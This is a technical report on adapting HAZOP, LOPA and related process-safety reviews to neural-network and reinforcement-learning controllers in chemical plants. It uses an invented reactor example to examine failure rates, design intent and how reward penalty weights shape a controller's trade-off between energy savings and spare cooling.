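# HAZOP, Control HAZOP and STPA Applied to Learned Controllers

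## Learned controllers and how plants are controlled and protected

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a team review of the design of an industrial plant. Engineers and operators go through the plant section by section, ask how each part could deviate from its intended operation, and record the possible causes, the potential harm and the existing safeguards. Chemical plants have used the method since about 1970. Two related methods focus on control. A control or computer HAZOP (CHAZOP) applies the same kind of review to the hardware, signals and software of the control system. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), analysts model a plant as controllers acting on processes and look for control actions that are unsafe in some context, even when no part has broken.

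Reviewers have mostly applied these methods to controllers that engineers wrote, whose logic anyone could look up. Some plants now run learned controllers, which a computer fitted to data or found by trial and error in a simulation. A learned controller, often a neural network, consists of thousands or more numerical weights, and no single weight stands for a rule. Without written logic, how much of each method still works depends a good deal on where the controller sits in the plant and which control and protection layers lie beneath it.

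### The layers of a plant

Field devices form the lowest layer of a plant's control system. Sensors measure temperature, pressure, flow and level, while valves and pumps physically act on the process. *Understand Advanced Process Control*, an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes three tiers above the field devices: regulatory control, advanced control and production control.

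Regulatory control runs in the distributed control system (DCS), the plant's ordinary computer control, which also handles the alarms and the operators' screens. Its unit is the loop: one measurement, one target value (the setpoint) and usually one valve. Most loops use a PID controller, which computes the valve position u from the error e, the gap between setpoint and measurement:

u = K · (e + (1/Tᵢ) ∫ e dt + T_d · de/dt)

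The first term responds to the present error, the second removes any persistent offset, and the third responds to how fast the error is changing. An engineer chooses K, Tᵢ and T_d, and anyone can read them off the screen. Each loop commands only its own valve. Himmel, Matschek and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes*, write that this layer responds in seconds.

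Supervisory control coordinates the loops by writing their setpoints and sometimes moving a valve directly. According to Skogestad (2023), *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, it is also responsible for switching targets when the plant reaches a limit and for keeping the valves in the loops below from running out of travel. Many refineries use model predictive control (MPC) for this. An MPC uses an explicit model of the plant to compute the sequence of moves with the lowest predicted cost within the stated limits. It applies only the first move, then repeats the calculation with fresh measurements, commonly about once a minute.

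Some plants add real-time optimization on top, which searches for the most profitable operating point. Skogestad writes the cost as J = p_F·F − p_P·P + p_Q·Q, the cost of the feed minus the value of the products plus the cost of the energy. This layer passes setpoints down every few hours or days. The lecture slides *Supervisory control* list real-time optimization as rarely used and manual control as still common, so operators and engineers do much of the optimization themselves.

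The layers work together only if their speeds differ enough. Skogestad's rule of thumb is that each layer should be at least 4 times slower than the one below it, and preferably 10 times. A loop with time constant τ covers a share 1 − e^(−t/τ) of the distance to a new setpoint in time t. At t = 4τ that share is 98.2%, which is close enough to complete for the upper layer to safely make its next move. If the ratio is about 3 or less, the two layers start to interact, and the plant can oscillate.

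Operators can intervene at most levels of this hierarchy. They can enter a new setpoint, switch a loop to manual and move its valve by hand, or take the supervisory layer out of service. Alarms prompt operators to act when a measurement leaves its normal range. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, typically assumes that an operator will fail to take the correct action one time in ten. It accepts a failure rate of one in a hundred only where alarms, instructions and training are exceptionally good.

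The safety instrumented system (SIS) is separate from everything described above, with its own sensors, logic and valves. When a measurement crosses a fixed limit, the SIS trips, meaning it puts the process into a safe state, usually by shutting it down. A trip function may go years without acting. Interlocks block an operator or the control system from taking an action that could start a hazard. HSE wants protective systems to be sufficiently independent of the control system, because the failure of a shared sensor or power supply could disable both at once.

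### How engineers make a learned controller

In its simplest form, a controller is a function u = π(y) that turns measurements y into actions u. An engineer writes π for a PID loop, but for a learned controller the engineer chooses only a general form, such as a neural network of a certain size. Training then sets the network's weights.

Imitation is the simplest way to train the network. Engineers collect records of measurements and of the actions that an operator or an existing controller took in response, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to minimize the difference between the network's output and the recorded action, measured for instance as mean squared error. Himmel and colleagues explain why this is useful. Some control laws need so much computation that they are hard to run live on plant hardware, and a network that approximates such a law needs little computation. The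 weakness of imitation is that records from a well-run reactor contain few examples of trouble.

Reinforcement learning works without examples. *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control* (Devarakonda, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes it in terms of a state, which is the plant's present condition, an action, and a reward, a number that scores the result and can combine cost, distance from setpoint and safety. Training searches for the policy, the rule from states to actions, with the largest expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The search involves a great many bad actions, so most of it takes place in a simulator. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes a bioprocess study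 that trained a policy at length on an approximate model and then adapted it to the true dynamics in a second round. The adapted policy outperformed an MPC with a nonlinear model.

The optimizer can also remain ordinary code, with only the plant model inside it learned. The network predicts, say, the column temperature ten minutes after a change in steam, and the optimizer searches over such predictions. An engineer can still read the objective and the limits, but not the reasons for a prediction. Himmel and colleagues also describe hybrid models, in which physical equations describe part of the plant's behavior and the network learns the rest. These extrapolate better than models built from data alone.

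A learned controller has a training range, the region of operating conditions that its data or simulator covered. Outside that range the network still produces an output, but nobody has evidence that the output is good. The range also goes out of date. Himmel and colleagues point out that historical data stop representing a plant once engineers modify it, equipment fouls or the operating regime changes.

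A learned controller can replace a PID loop and adjust valves directly. Yokogawa, a Japanese supplier of control systems, now sells this as a standard function. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) reports that a version of Yokogawa's distributed control system (DCS) released on November 19, 2026 runs a reinforcement-learning block in the same controller as the ordinary loops, after a 35-day trial on a Japanese distillation column in 2022. HSE's guidance still describes expert systems as tools that normally advise operators. Under that guidance, using a learning system for direct process control "should be considered novel" and needs its own risk assessment.

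In the other position, the learned controller sits above the PID loops and writes their setpoints, which makes it a learned optimizer. Bloor and colleagues describe a version with an MPC in between, where the learned part sets an economic schedule and the MPC keeps the plant within its constraints. More modestly, a learned system can tune the constants of a PID loop and leave the PID formula in place.

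It also matters whether the weights stay fixed. Himmel and colleagues distinguish training before operation, during operation, and between runs. With frozen weights and no random element, a controller always gives the same output for the same measurements, so the version that runs is the one the team reviewed. If training continues during operation, the review may soon be out of date. Retraining between runs suits batch plants, where some data arrive only at the end of a batch and engineers can check the new version between batches.

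### The example plant

The plant described here is invented. It serves as the test case for each method from now on.

Raw material flows into a stirred reactor, where it turns into product and gives off heat. Cooling water in a jacket around the reactor carries the heat away. A hotter mixture reacts faster and gives off more heat, so if the cooling falls behind, the temperature can climb at a growing rate, which engineers call a runaway.

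The mixture then goes to a distillation column, which separates it by boiling. Product leaves at the bottom. Unreacted raw material rises to the top as vapor, and a water-cooled condenser turns it back into liquid. Part of the liquid returns to the column as reflux, which sharpens the separation. The rest collects in a tank, and a pump recycles it to the reactor. Before entering the column, the hot stream from the reactor warms the column's base, which reduces the steam needed by the reboiler, the boiler at the bottom. The reactor jacket and the condenser draw their cooling water from the same supply.

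A learned optimizer sits above the DCS. It is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator of the plant, and its weights stay fixed in operation. Once a minute it reads 40 measurements and writes six setpoints: feed rate, reactor temperature, cooling-water supply, recycle rate, column reflux and reboiler steam. DCS loops, not the optimizer, move the valves; for example, the reactor-temperature loop adjusts the water valve on the jacket. A high-temperature trip sits below these loops and has its own sensor, logic and valves. When the reactor gets too hot, the trip shuts off feed and recycle and sends full cooling water to the jacket. This cooling works only if there is water in the supply.

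Skogestad's time-scale separation between the optimizer and the loops depends on the size of the optimizer's moves as well as on its one-minute interval. The optimizer is slow enough for a temperature loop that settles in ten minutes if its moves are small and add up over an hour, but not if it makes large moves every minute. In an MPC, an engineer sets this speed with an explicit penalty on the size of the moves, whereas the learned optimizer's speed results from training, even if the reward contains a similar penalty.

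### The HAZOP procedure

*HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow* (Crawley, 2018) traces the origins of HAZOP to 1964, when the Heavy Organic Chemicals Division of Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) applied method study, a technique for questioning each step of a piece of work, to the design of a phenol plant. Plants were growing fast at the time and some performed badly. One para-xylene unit took about three years to reach full capacity, and ICI abandoned a vinyl acetate plant within six months of its first start-up. The full method was first used in 1968, on a boiler plant, and the Chemical Industries Association published a guide in 1977. ICI had meant the method for the steady state of large continuous plants. Crawley notes that batch processes needed a different approach and that users did not always recognise this.

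A HAZOP study normally takes place during final design, before construction. The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) describes a team of about five to eight members, with a chair who has experience of the method and is independent of the plant's operator. The team works through the plant one node at a time. A node is usually a pipe section or a vessel, but it can also be a control loop, according to Primatech, a process-safety consultancy. For each node, an engineer explains the design intent, for instance that a line carries water at a certain flow rate and temperature.

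The team then combines a parameter of that intent, such as flow, with a guideword. The seven standard guidewords are "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than". Each combination describes a deviation, which is a departure from the design intent. For example, "no" with "flow" gives no flow, and "as well as" with "composition" gives contamination. The team skips combinations that have no meaning, such as "no temperature".

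For each deviation, the team looks for causes, then consequences, then existing safeguards. If the safeguards seem too weak for the possible harm, the team records an action and names the person responsible for it. The meeting is meant to find problems, and solutions can wait. Many rows of the worksheet end without an action. In the New South Wales Department of Planning's worked example of a kerosene recovery column, the team lists a failed pump and a jammed valve as causes of low feed flow, finds that the reboiler can handle the result, and moves on. The work is slow. Primatech allows about two hours for a simple node and four to six or more for a complex one.

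One row for the example plant might read as follows.

| Node | Guideword + parameter | Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling-water line to reactor jacket | Less + flow | Low flow | Debris blocks the strainer in the line | Jacket removes less heat; reactor temperature rises; possible runaway | High-temperature alarm with operator response; high-temperature trip | Instrument engineer: add a low-flow alarm. Process engineer: check whether shutting off the feed is enough without full cooling |

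The second action is needed because the full cooling that the trip calls for has to flow through the same blocked strainer, and the material already in the reactor keeps reacting after the feed stops. Other causes belong in the same row, including a failed pump, a jammed valve, and a cooling-water supply setpoint that the learned optimizer has set too low.

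## Control system failure as a cause in a process HAZOP

In most HAZOP worksheets the control system appears as a cause. When a team discusses low cooling flow to the example plant's reactor jacket, somebody points out that the reactor-temperature loop could fail and close the water valve. The team writes this down in a few words and goes on to the consequences:

| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguards |
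|---|---|---|---|
| Less cooling in the reactor jacket | Reactor-temperature loop fails, water valve closes | Temperature rises; possible runaway | High-temperature trip; high-temperature alarm with operator response |

The cause "loop fails" covers several faults. The sensor may read too low, so that the loop cuts the cooling to a hot reactor. A DCS card may break, the valve may stick, or an operator may have left the loop in manual. IEC 61511 is the international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants. Its guidance part, reprinted by the Bureau of Indian Standards as *Functional Safety* (2008), likewise attributes control system failure to the sensor, the valve or the control system. The team does not need to choose between these faults, because the valve closes in every case.

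The failed loop does not count as a safeguard. HSE treats control system failure as part of the sequence that starts the hazard and does not count the control system as risk reduction. The same rule applies to equipment that the loop shares with other functions. An alarm that uses the loop's sensor will not sound when that sensor reads low, so the alarm in the table counts only if it has a separate sensor. A second DCS loop could count as a safeguard, but *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) requires it to have its own sensor, input card, processor, output card and valve. The trip easily meets this requirement.

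The row also depends on an unwritten assumption that the feed, the recycle and the cooling-water supply are all running as designed when the water valve closes.

### The convention against combined failures

Process engineers call a scenario with two independent causes at the same time "double jeopardy", and HAZOP teams normally leave it out. According to the Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, two independent causes occur at nearly the same instant about once in 10,000 years. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If two loops fail at rates λ₁ and λ₂, and the failures last τ₁ and τ₂, they overlap about λ₁λ₂(τ₁ + τ₂) times a year. If each loop fails once in ten years and takes two days to repair, that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 4/365, or about once in 9,000 years.

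The convention does not apply to a cause followed by a failed safeguard, which is how accidents usually happen and belongs in every study. It also depends on failures being repaired quickly. If one of the two failures goes unnoticed for three months, the same calculation gives an overlap about once in 400 years.

It also does not cover two failures that share a cause. The Process Improvement Institute gives the example of two electric pumps that feed a high-pressure cracking unit in parallel. If one stops, the plant loses production. If both stop, hot fluid at 1,500 psi can flow back towards a tank that normally holds 150 psi. Nearly all teams would record the loss of both pumps as a single cause, "power loss".

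Some teams apply the convention too freely. Primatech warns that practitioners who record only single failures may miss important scenarios and underestimate risk. NOPSEMA's *Hazard identification* (2022), guidance from the Australian offshore safety regulator, tells operators not to dismiss dangerous combinations as double jeopardy. The Process Improvement Institute describes an explosion that followed two separate mistakes during one start-up. The HAZOP team had judged the combination not credible, so the engineers had not sized the relief valve for it. A temperature interlock that could have stopped the reaction was bypassed.

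### How often a control loop fails

A HAZOP row says what could happen. To judge whether the safeguards are enough, many companies take the serious rows into a layer of protection analysis (LOPA). Bridges and Dowell were two of its originators in the 1990s, and with Massello they estimate that analysts have since carried out several million. The calculation multiplies the yearly frequency of the cause by the probability that each independent safeguard fails when needed:

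f = f_cause × P₁ × P₂ × …

For the failed temperature loop, f_cause is customarily taken as 0.1 per year. If the operator misses one alarm in ten and the trip fails one time in a hundred, the estimated runaway frequency is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴ per year, or one in 10,000 years. The company compares this estimate, which gives only the order of magnitude, with its own target.

The figure of 0.1 failures a year comes from clause 8.2.2 of IEC 61511, which forbids analysts to assume a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour for an ordinary control system. That is the wording in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-1* (2003). The current edition words the clause slightly differently but gives the same number, according to Ed Marszal, who heads the consultancy Kenexis and has worked on the American committee for the standard since 1994. A year has 8,760 hours, so the limit is 0.088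 failures a year, or about one every eleven years. Most companies round it to one every ten years.

A dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour separates ordinary control loops from safety equipment. Control functions with rates between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ per hour belong to safety integrity level 1, the lowest grade of safety equipment in the standard. A company that claims such a rate for an ordinary loop must therefore design, maintain and test it as safety equipment.

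Marszal considers 0.1 dangerous failures per loop per year pessimistic for real loops. At that rate, a small plant with 100 loops would have ten a year, and few plants have that many. The margin is there because operators can put a loop in manual, and engineers can often change its settings, without the formal review that other plant changes go through. The company standards that contain the figure apply it to every loop, whatever its service.

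Bridges and colleagues complain that analysts pick such values from lists without checking whether their own equipment achieves them. They want each value to cover everything within the boundary of the cause, including bypasses and human error, and the plant to maintain its equipment so that the value stays true. HSE also asks for evidence from operating experience in a similar application, a reliability analysis or industry data.

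### The argument that a learned controller adds nothing new

Since the team need not know why the valve closed, it may seem to make no difference whether a broken sensor or a neural network closed it. The argument rests on four premises:

1. A controller can cause harm only through an actuator, such as a valve or a pump.
2. The HAZOP team has already considered each actuator at its extremes.
3. Actuators go wrong one at a time.
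4. Engineers know how often this happens.

If all four are true, the existing worksheet already covers the learned optimizer in the example plant. The four are not equally strong.

It is very nearly right that harm passes through an actuator, because the optimizer acts on the plant only through the DCS loops. But the optimizer can also do harm by leaving a setpoint alone. Suppose the cooling water warms up on a summer afternoon and the optimizer leaves the flow setpoint unchanged. No valve has moved wrongly and the flow is normal, but the reactor gets too little cooling. A team that looks only for valves that move will miss this case, although the harm still comes from a valve in the wrong position.

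Considering each actuator only at its extremes is enough for many hazards, because the extreme is the worst case. For example, the less water reaches the jacket, the hotter the reactor becomes, so a closed valve is worse than a half-closed one. With reactor temperature, however, a moderate error may be worse than an extreme one. If the optimizer sets the temperature far too low, the reaction nearly stops and the operators notice the loss of product. If it sets the temperature 10 °C too low, the reaction may run at half speed for hours, which is harder to notice. Unreacted material builds up in the reactor and the recycle, and when the temperature returns to normal there is more of it to react than the designers expected. A team that thinks only in terms of "valve closed" and "valve open" could overlook this hazard.

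**Actuators go wrong one at a time.** The optimizer breaks this pattern because it writes six setpoints every minute. A rough calculation for the reactor shows why this matters. It assumes that the jacket can remove at most 1.5 times the heat that the reactor normally gives off, and that this capacity is proportional to the water supply. It also assumes that the reaction rate doubles with every 10 °C rise and that the heat given off is proportional to the feed. Suppose the optimizer raises the reactor temperature by 3 °C, raises the feed by 10% and lowers the water supply by 15%.

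| Change | Heat given off (normal = 1) | Most heat the jacket can remove |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Temperature +3 °C | 1.23 | 1.50 |
| Feed +10% | 1.10 | 1.50 |
| Water supply −15% | 1.00 | 1.28 |
| Temperature and feed | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Temperature and water supply | 1.23 | 1.28 |
| Feed and water supply | 1.10 | 1.28 |
| All three | 1.35 | 1.28 |

Each change is harmless alone or paired with one other, but with all three the jacket cannot remove heat fast enough. The temperature loop responds correctly by opening its water valve fully, and the reactor still gets hotter. The model is crude (for instance, it ignores that a faster reaction uses up its material sooner), but a real reactor with a limited cooling margin has the same kind of weakness. Pasman and Rogers, in their review *HAZOP*, credit the engineer Nancy Leveson with the general point that accidents can come from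 faulty interactions between components that all work correctly.

The trip is less independent of this cause than it was of the failed loop. Suppose it acts at 5 °C above the normal temperature, where the reaction gives off about 1.41 times the normal heat even without the extra feed. With a full water supply, the jacket could remove 1.5 times the normal heat, and the reactor would start to cool at once. With the supply 15% down, it can remove only 1.28 times, so the temperature keeps rising after the trip until the reaction has used up enough material. One wrong output has therefore started the event and weakened the safeguard against it. According to Bridges and colleagues, an analyst cannot use LOPA if the layers are not independent, and has to build a fault tree or an event tree, which are diagrams that trace how failures combine.

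The double jeopardy convention does not exclude the event, because there is only one cause. The rule for the two pumps applies, so the team should enter something like "learned optimizer writes wrong setpoints" as a cause in its own right. The rest of that row is harder to fill in than for a power loss, which always leaves both pumps stopped. If each of the six setpoints can be low, normal or high, there are 3⁶ − 1 = 728 wrong combinations, and only 12 of them have a single wrong setpoint. At ten minutes each, the whole set would take about 120 hours, or 30 half-day sessions, and Pasman and Rogers recommend that sessions last no longer than half a day.

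The premise that loops fail separately is much better justified for ordinary loops. They may share a processor, but *Applicability of LOPA Summation on Scenarios with Multiple Bpcs Failure* (2024) puts the processor's failure rate at least a hundred times below that of sensors and valves, so the processor still works in 99 of 100 loop failures. When the optimizer goes wrong, the shared part is at fault. The same is true of an MPC or an operator who changes several setpoints together, so the problem is older than learned controllers.

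The customary failure rate of 0.1 a year covers sensors, electronics, valves and the people who maintain them, but not a network that runs on healthy hardware and calculates a plausible but wrong setpoint. IEC 61511 separates these cases by distinguishing random hardware failures from systematic ones. Random hardware failures come from wear and similar processes, and they occur at predictable rates across large numbers of components. A systematic failure has a definite cause, such as an error in a specification or a program, and recurs whenever that cause does until somebody changes the design. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, nobody can quantify the rate of systematic failures statistically, because the events that lead to them are hard to predict.

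The errors of a learned optimizer with fixed weights closely fit the description of systematic failures, because they recur whenever the same measurements do. Suppose the optimizer sets the water supply too low whenever the water is warm and the condenser is fouled, and these conditions coincide five times each summer. That is 50 times the customary frequency for this cause. With the same alarm and trip as before, LOPA gives 5 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.005 runaways a year, or one in 200 years instead of one in 10,000. So many demands would also change how engineers have to rate the trip.

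The operators might notice after the first summer and switch the optimizer off, if the alarm sounded and somebody investigated. Bridges and colleagues expect 20 to 100 near-miss reports for every accident with losses, but find that industry files about two. If a temperature rises, sets off an alarm and comes down again, there may be no report.

Operating experience takes a long time to provide a better number. If a system runs for T years without a failure, the data rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/T a year. Supporting a rate of 0.1 a year would therefore take 30 years without a failure. Even if nothing went wrong, the 35-day distillation trial of Yokogawa's learned controller could rule out only rates above about 31 failures a year, and a trial that short covers only one season's weather. Engineers can, however, reproduce systematic failures. If the weights are fixed,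 they can run the optimizer in a simulator under the suspect conditions and see what it does, but they have to think of those conditions first.

None of this conflicts with clause 8.2.2, which sets only the lowest frequency an analyst may claim. A team may assume that the optimizer goes wrong once a year, or once a month. Until a plant has its own evidence, a deliberately high frequency is easier to defend than 0.1 per year.

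### Where the usual treatment is enough

For a learned controller that replaces one PID loop and moves one valve, the existing row needs little change except to the frequency. The valve can close or open regardless of what controls it, and the team has already worked through the consequences. But if the team assumes one wrong closure a year instead of one in ten years, the LOPA result for the reactor becomes ten times worse, and the company may need a more reliable trip. The team should still ask about moderate errors that last a long time, as with the low reactor temperature.

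The optimizer can also break down in familiar ways, as when its computer stops or its link to the DCS fails. If the DCS then holds the last setpoints, the plant keeps running under its ordinary control loops, and the usual hardware failure figures apply.

The reason for a wrong valve position also matters less where a safeguard can handle the worst combination. If engineers have sized the reactor's relief valve for a runaway at full feed with no cooling, it covers the three-setpoint event too. The analysis still needs a realistic failure rate for the relief valve. Bridges and colleagues report that relief valves at several companies failed between 0.1% and 2% of the time, while the isolation valves next to them were wrongly closed in 1% to 4% of cases, despite tags marking them as sealed open. For a relief valve with such isolation valves, they would assume one failure in ten demands until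 the site's own audits support a lower rate.

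## What counts as the design intent of a learned controller

A HAZOP team that accepts the learned optimizer as a cause of deviations still has to recognize when its output is wrong. A failed loop is easy to spot because the water valve closes while the reactor gets hotter, but a wrong setpoint from the optimizer can look like any other setpoint. The team can call it a deviation only if somebody has stated what the optimizer ought to do.

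Primatech defines design intent as the process behaviors that the designers require or want. It treats the control scheme as a critical part of that intent, which is one reason it values having a control engineer on the team. The intent of a PID loop can be stated in one sentence, such as "hold the reactor at its temperature setpoint by moving the jacket's water valve." The intent of a learned controller can be sought in four places, which may conflict.

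### Four sources of intent

A section of plant has a design intent that doesn't depend on what controls it. Suppose engineers designed the example plant's cooling-water supply to deliver a total of 1,000 m³/h to the reactor jacket and the condenser. A HAZOP team would record that figure as the design intent when it began studying the node.

A functional specification sets out what the controller reads, what it may change and what it has to achieve. Microsoft's published sample for a learned reactor controller covers the measurements, the reward and the conditions to vary in training. It gives the coolant temperature a range of 10 to 800 K. Nitrogen is solid at 10 K, so the range describes a simulation, and a HAZOP team cannot use it to learn how the plant should be run.

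The training objective is the reward in reinforcement learning, or the loss (the error to minimize) in imitation learning. *Adaptive control for circulating cooling water system using deep reinforcement learning*, which covers a controller for two cooling-water valves, treats the reward as the task's objective function. A reward is more exact than most specifications because it assigns a number to every situation and action.

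The training data record what operators or older controllers did, so they are a poor standard for design intent when that behavior was poor. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, simulated a polymerization reactor under 100 randomly tuned PI controllers (PID without the derivative term) and trained a network to copy them. The hardest test was a change of product grade. On a scale where the worst PI run scores 0 and the best 100, the PI runs averaged 41.4 in that test and the copy scored 4.7. The copy had picked up the PI controllers' slow corrections. An agent trained on the same data by reinforcement learning scored 88.4. If the data defined the design intent, this agent would count as deviating from it, even though it controlled the reactor better than the copy.

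Sobhani reported a similar case in a conference talk. A reinforcement-learning agent finished a chemical process about 20% faster than the human experts' model batch, with a comparable yield and within the temperature limits. If the experts' batch is the design intent, every batch the agent runs is a deviation.

### A cooling-water cut that sets off no alarm

Suppose the optimizer in the example plant lowers the cooling-water supply from 1,000 to 800 m³/h and keeps it there. The power of a variable-speed pump falls roughly with the cube of the flow, so a pump that drew 100 kW now draws about 51 kW. The temperature loop compensates by opening the jacket valve further, and the reactor stays at its setpoint. The condenser runs slightly warmer, but every measurement is inside its alarm limits.

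| Source of intent | Content for the cooling-water supply | Is 800 m³/h a deviation? |
|---|---|---|
| Plant section | Deliver 1,000 m³/h | Yes, "less flow" |
| Functional specification | Minimize energy cost and keep all measurements within alarm limits | No |
| Reward | Energy costs money; a runaway incurs a penalty | No, it scores better than 1,000 m³/h |
| Past operation | Operators kept the flow between 950 and 1,050 m³/h | Yes |

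These answers also depend on how the team words the intent. If the team had recorded the plant section's intent as "cool the reactor", the lower flow would satisfy it.

The cut is dangerous because it leaves too little spare cooling to cool the reactor after a trip. By the earlier rough figures, the jacket can now remove 1.2 times the reactor's normal heat instead of 1.5 times, but cooling after a trip takes 1.41 times. Any supply below about 94% of the design flow is too little.

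The original HAZOP treated low flow as a fault in a plant otherwise running as designed. Here low flow is the normal condition, and every other row of the worksheet starts from it. If debris in the jacket's strainer cuts the available cooling by a quarter, the jacket can still remove enough heat at full supply, 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.13 times the normal amount. At the reduced supply it can remove only 0.9 times the normal amount, and the reactor heats up. The old worksheet's entries for this blockage and for the trip as its safeguard are therefore no longer right.

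This is a good reason to use the intent of the plant section as the reference for deviations. If the team used the reward instead, a perfectly trained optimizer could never deviate, and the study would miss any mistake in the reward itself. Primatech warns practitioners against confusing deviations with their causes. Here, the deviation is too little spare cooling, and the cause is a reward that penalizes pumping and gives no credit for spare cooling.

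### Safety as a penalty weight

Rewards usually express safety as a cost. For the example plant, the reward for each minute could be

r = value of product − cost of feed and energy − w · R

where R is 1 in the minute when a runaway starts and 0 otherwise, and w is the penalty weight. If everything else is in dollars, then w is the price of a runaway.

That price determines whether the water cut pays. Saving 49 kW for 8,000 hours a year at $0.10 per kWh is worth about $39,000. With the trip, the earlier estimate of the runaway frequency was 10⁻⁴ per year. If the trip no longer deserves any credit, the estimate rises to 10⁻² per year, so the cut adds 0.0099 runaways a year. It raises the expected reward whenever

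w < 39,000 / 0.0099 ≈ $4 million.

If the weight w is $1 million, a company that would pay far more than that to avoid an explosion has set it too low. A HAZOP team can point this out without understanding neural networks.

Even a high weight has no effect if the event never occurs in training. In the example plant, a runaway needs a failed loop and a missed alarm. If the simulator contains no loop failures, R is always 0 and training produces the same controller whether w is $1 million or $1 billion. Even if the simulator includes loop failures at realistic rates, so that runaways occur at 10⁻² per year, 50 simulated years have a 61% chance of containing none. The team should therefore check how often the penalty occurred in training as well as how large it was.

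Published weights come from various sources. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) gave the agents in a simulated chemical plant a penalty of 25,600 for each unsafe state. The designers started at 100 and doubled the penalty until the agents became less safe. They chose the weight that trained best and did not derive it from the harm an unsafe state would do.

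A weight can also have a more explicit basis. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent et al., 2026) describes a learned controller on a real factory heating network. Its reward measures electricity, gas and maintenance in money and weights other terms, such as temperature errors and frequent switching, relative to these costs. The designers justified those weights by reference to the old rule-based controller. A reviewer can at least check such weights against a known way of running the system.

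Some rewards have no separate safety term. For example, *Q‑Learning-Based Multivariate Nonlinear Model Predictive Controller* uses a reward for a batch reactor that penalizes the squared temperature error and abrupt changes to the coolant flow and the heater. A temperature five degrees too high therefore receives the same penalty as one five degrees too low, although only overheating can lead to a runaway.

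Designers can avoid choosing w by hand. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024), designers state limits on the plant's condition, and training adjusts the multipliers that play the role of w, more slowly than it adjusts the controller. The team can then question the limits, which is easier than questioning an abstract weight, but it also has to ask how strictly they apply. Bloor and colleagues write such a limit as a probability, P(state within limits) ≥ 1 − δ, at each time step. With one-minute steps and δ = 0.001, the plant could spend almost nine hours a year outside its limits. They also note that a common form of constrained reinforcement learning meets limits only on average, which is usually not enough for engineering systems.

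### Agents trained to avoid runaway

Braniff and Tian (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)*, tested a penalty on a simulated reactor modeled on a real accident. Two reactions in it produce hydrogen. The second also gives off a great deal of heat and becomes significant at about 480 K, so the designers set the safety limit there, only 5 K above the normal operating temperature. The agent had to bring the reactor to its steady state. If the temperature exceeded 480 K, the run stopped and the agent received a penalty of 100,000.

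Two agents learned with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, one from a good random starting point and one from a poor one. A third was built to start as an exact copy of an MPC whose constraints included the temperature limit, and it then learned further. Each agent trained for 50 runs and took the same ten tests before and after.

| Agent | Limit violations in training | Average test cost before training | Average test cost after training |
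|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, good start | 1 | 800 | 664 |
| Standard, poor start | 9 | over 30,000 | 604 |
| Starting from the MPC | 0 | 94 | 92 |

All three agents had the same penalty but different starting points. The two standard agents could learn about the limit only by crossing it, and the one that crossed it nine times ended up slightly better than the one that crossed it once. The third agent's controller included the limit before training started.

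Each agent was trained only once, so the violation counts are only illustrative. The third agent's protection is also limited, because the MPC's guarantees hold for a linear approximation of the reactor and further training can change the controller. In four of the ten tests, the agent did slightly worse after training than before. The experiment shows that an agent can be slow to learn a limit from a penalty. The reward contained no energy price, so the experiment does not show what an agent does when it is rewarded for saving money by running close to a limit.

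The reward in Durkin and colleagues' polymerization study has a problem that a HAZOP team could find by reading it. The reactor runs at 350 to 355 K, and a runaway starts at about 365 K. The formula subtracts 1,000 when the temperature error falls below −50, a condition labeled thermal runaway. If the error is the setpoint minus the measurement, the penalty begins at 400 K or more, when the runaway is already far advanced. The accompanying text instead describes a penalty for a reactor temperature below −50 °C, which is far too cold to be a runaway.

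Other parts of that reward are also questionable. The agent gains a point for each degree the error shrinks and loses one for each degree it grows. Over a run, these points add up to the starting error minus the final error, so an agent that lets the temperature rise too high and then brings it back down loses little except the bonus for staying near the setpoint. The discount factor is 0.9 per half-hour step, so the penalty for a runaway a day ahead is about 6 points instead of 1,000. The best agent still controlled the simulated reactor well, averaging 92 across a start-up and two grade changes. None of those scenarios included a loss of cooling, when the faults in the reward would matter most.

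A penalty for runaway also needs a definition of runaway. In *Self-learning Agents in Process and Systems Engineering*, a set of slides on agents for reactor control, Kummer asks how to detect a runaway and then "How much do I penalise my agent for behaving unsafely?" According to *Genetic programming-based development of thermal runaway criteria*, common runaway criteria can give unreasonable predictions because they ignore the maximum temperature the equipment allows.

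### Incomplete intent in ordinary loops

The full design intent of an ordinary control loop is rarely written down either. Primatech says that no universal standard fixes what a design intent should contain, and that teams often pick parameters from a checklist and so probably miss scenarios. Few worksheets state how far a temperature may overshoot or how much spare cooling the plant should keep. Human operators also turn down pumps to save energy.

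Gaps in the stated intent matter less for a single PID loop. The loop reads one measurement, moves one valve and follows a formula, so a reader can infer most of the missing intent from the setpoint. The optimizer reads 40 measurements and writes six setpoints, and training can exploit any combination that the reward leaves free to increase profit. Training will tend to remove spare cooling, for example, because it costs money and the reward has no term for it. The same applies to any optimizer with an economic objective, including an MPC, although an engineer can read the limits in an MPC. For a learned controller that replaces a single PID loop, "hold this temperature" is still a nearly sufficient statement of intent.

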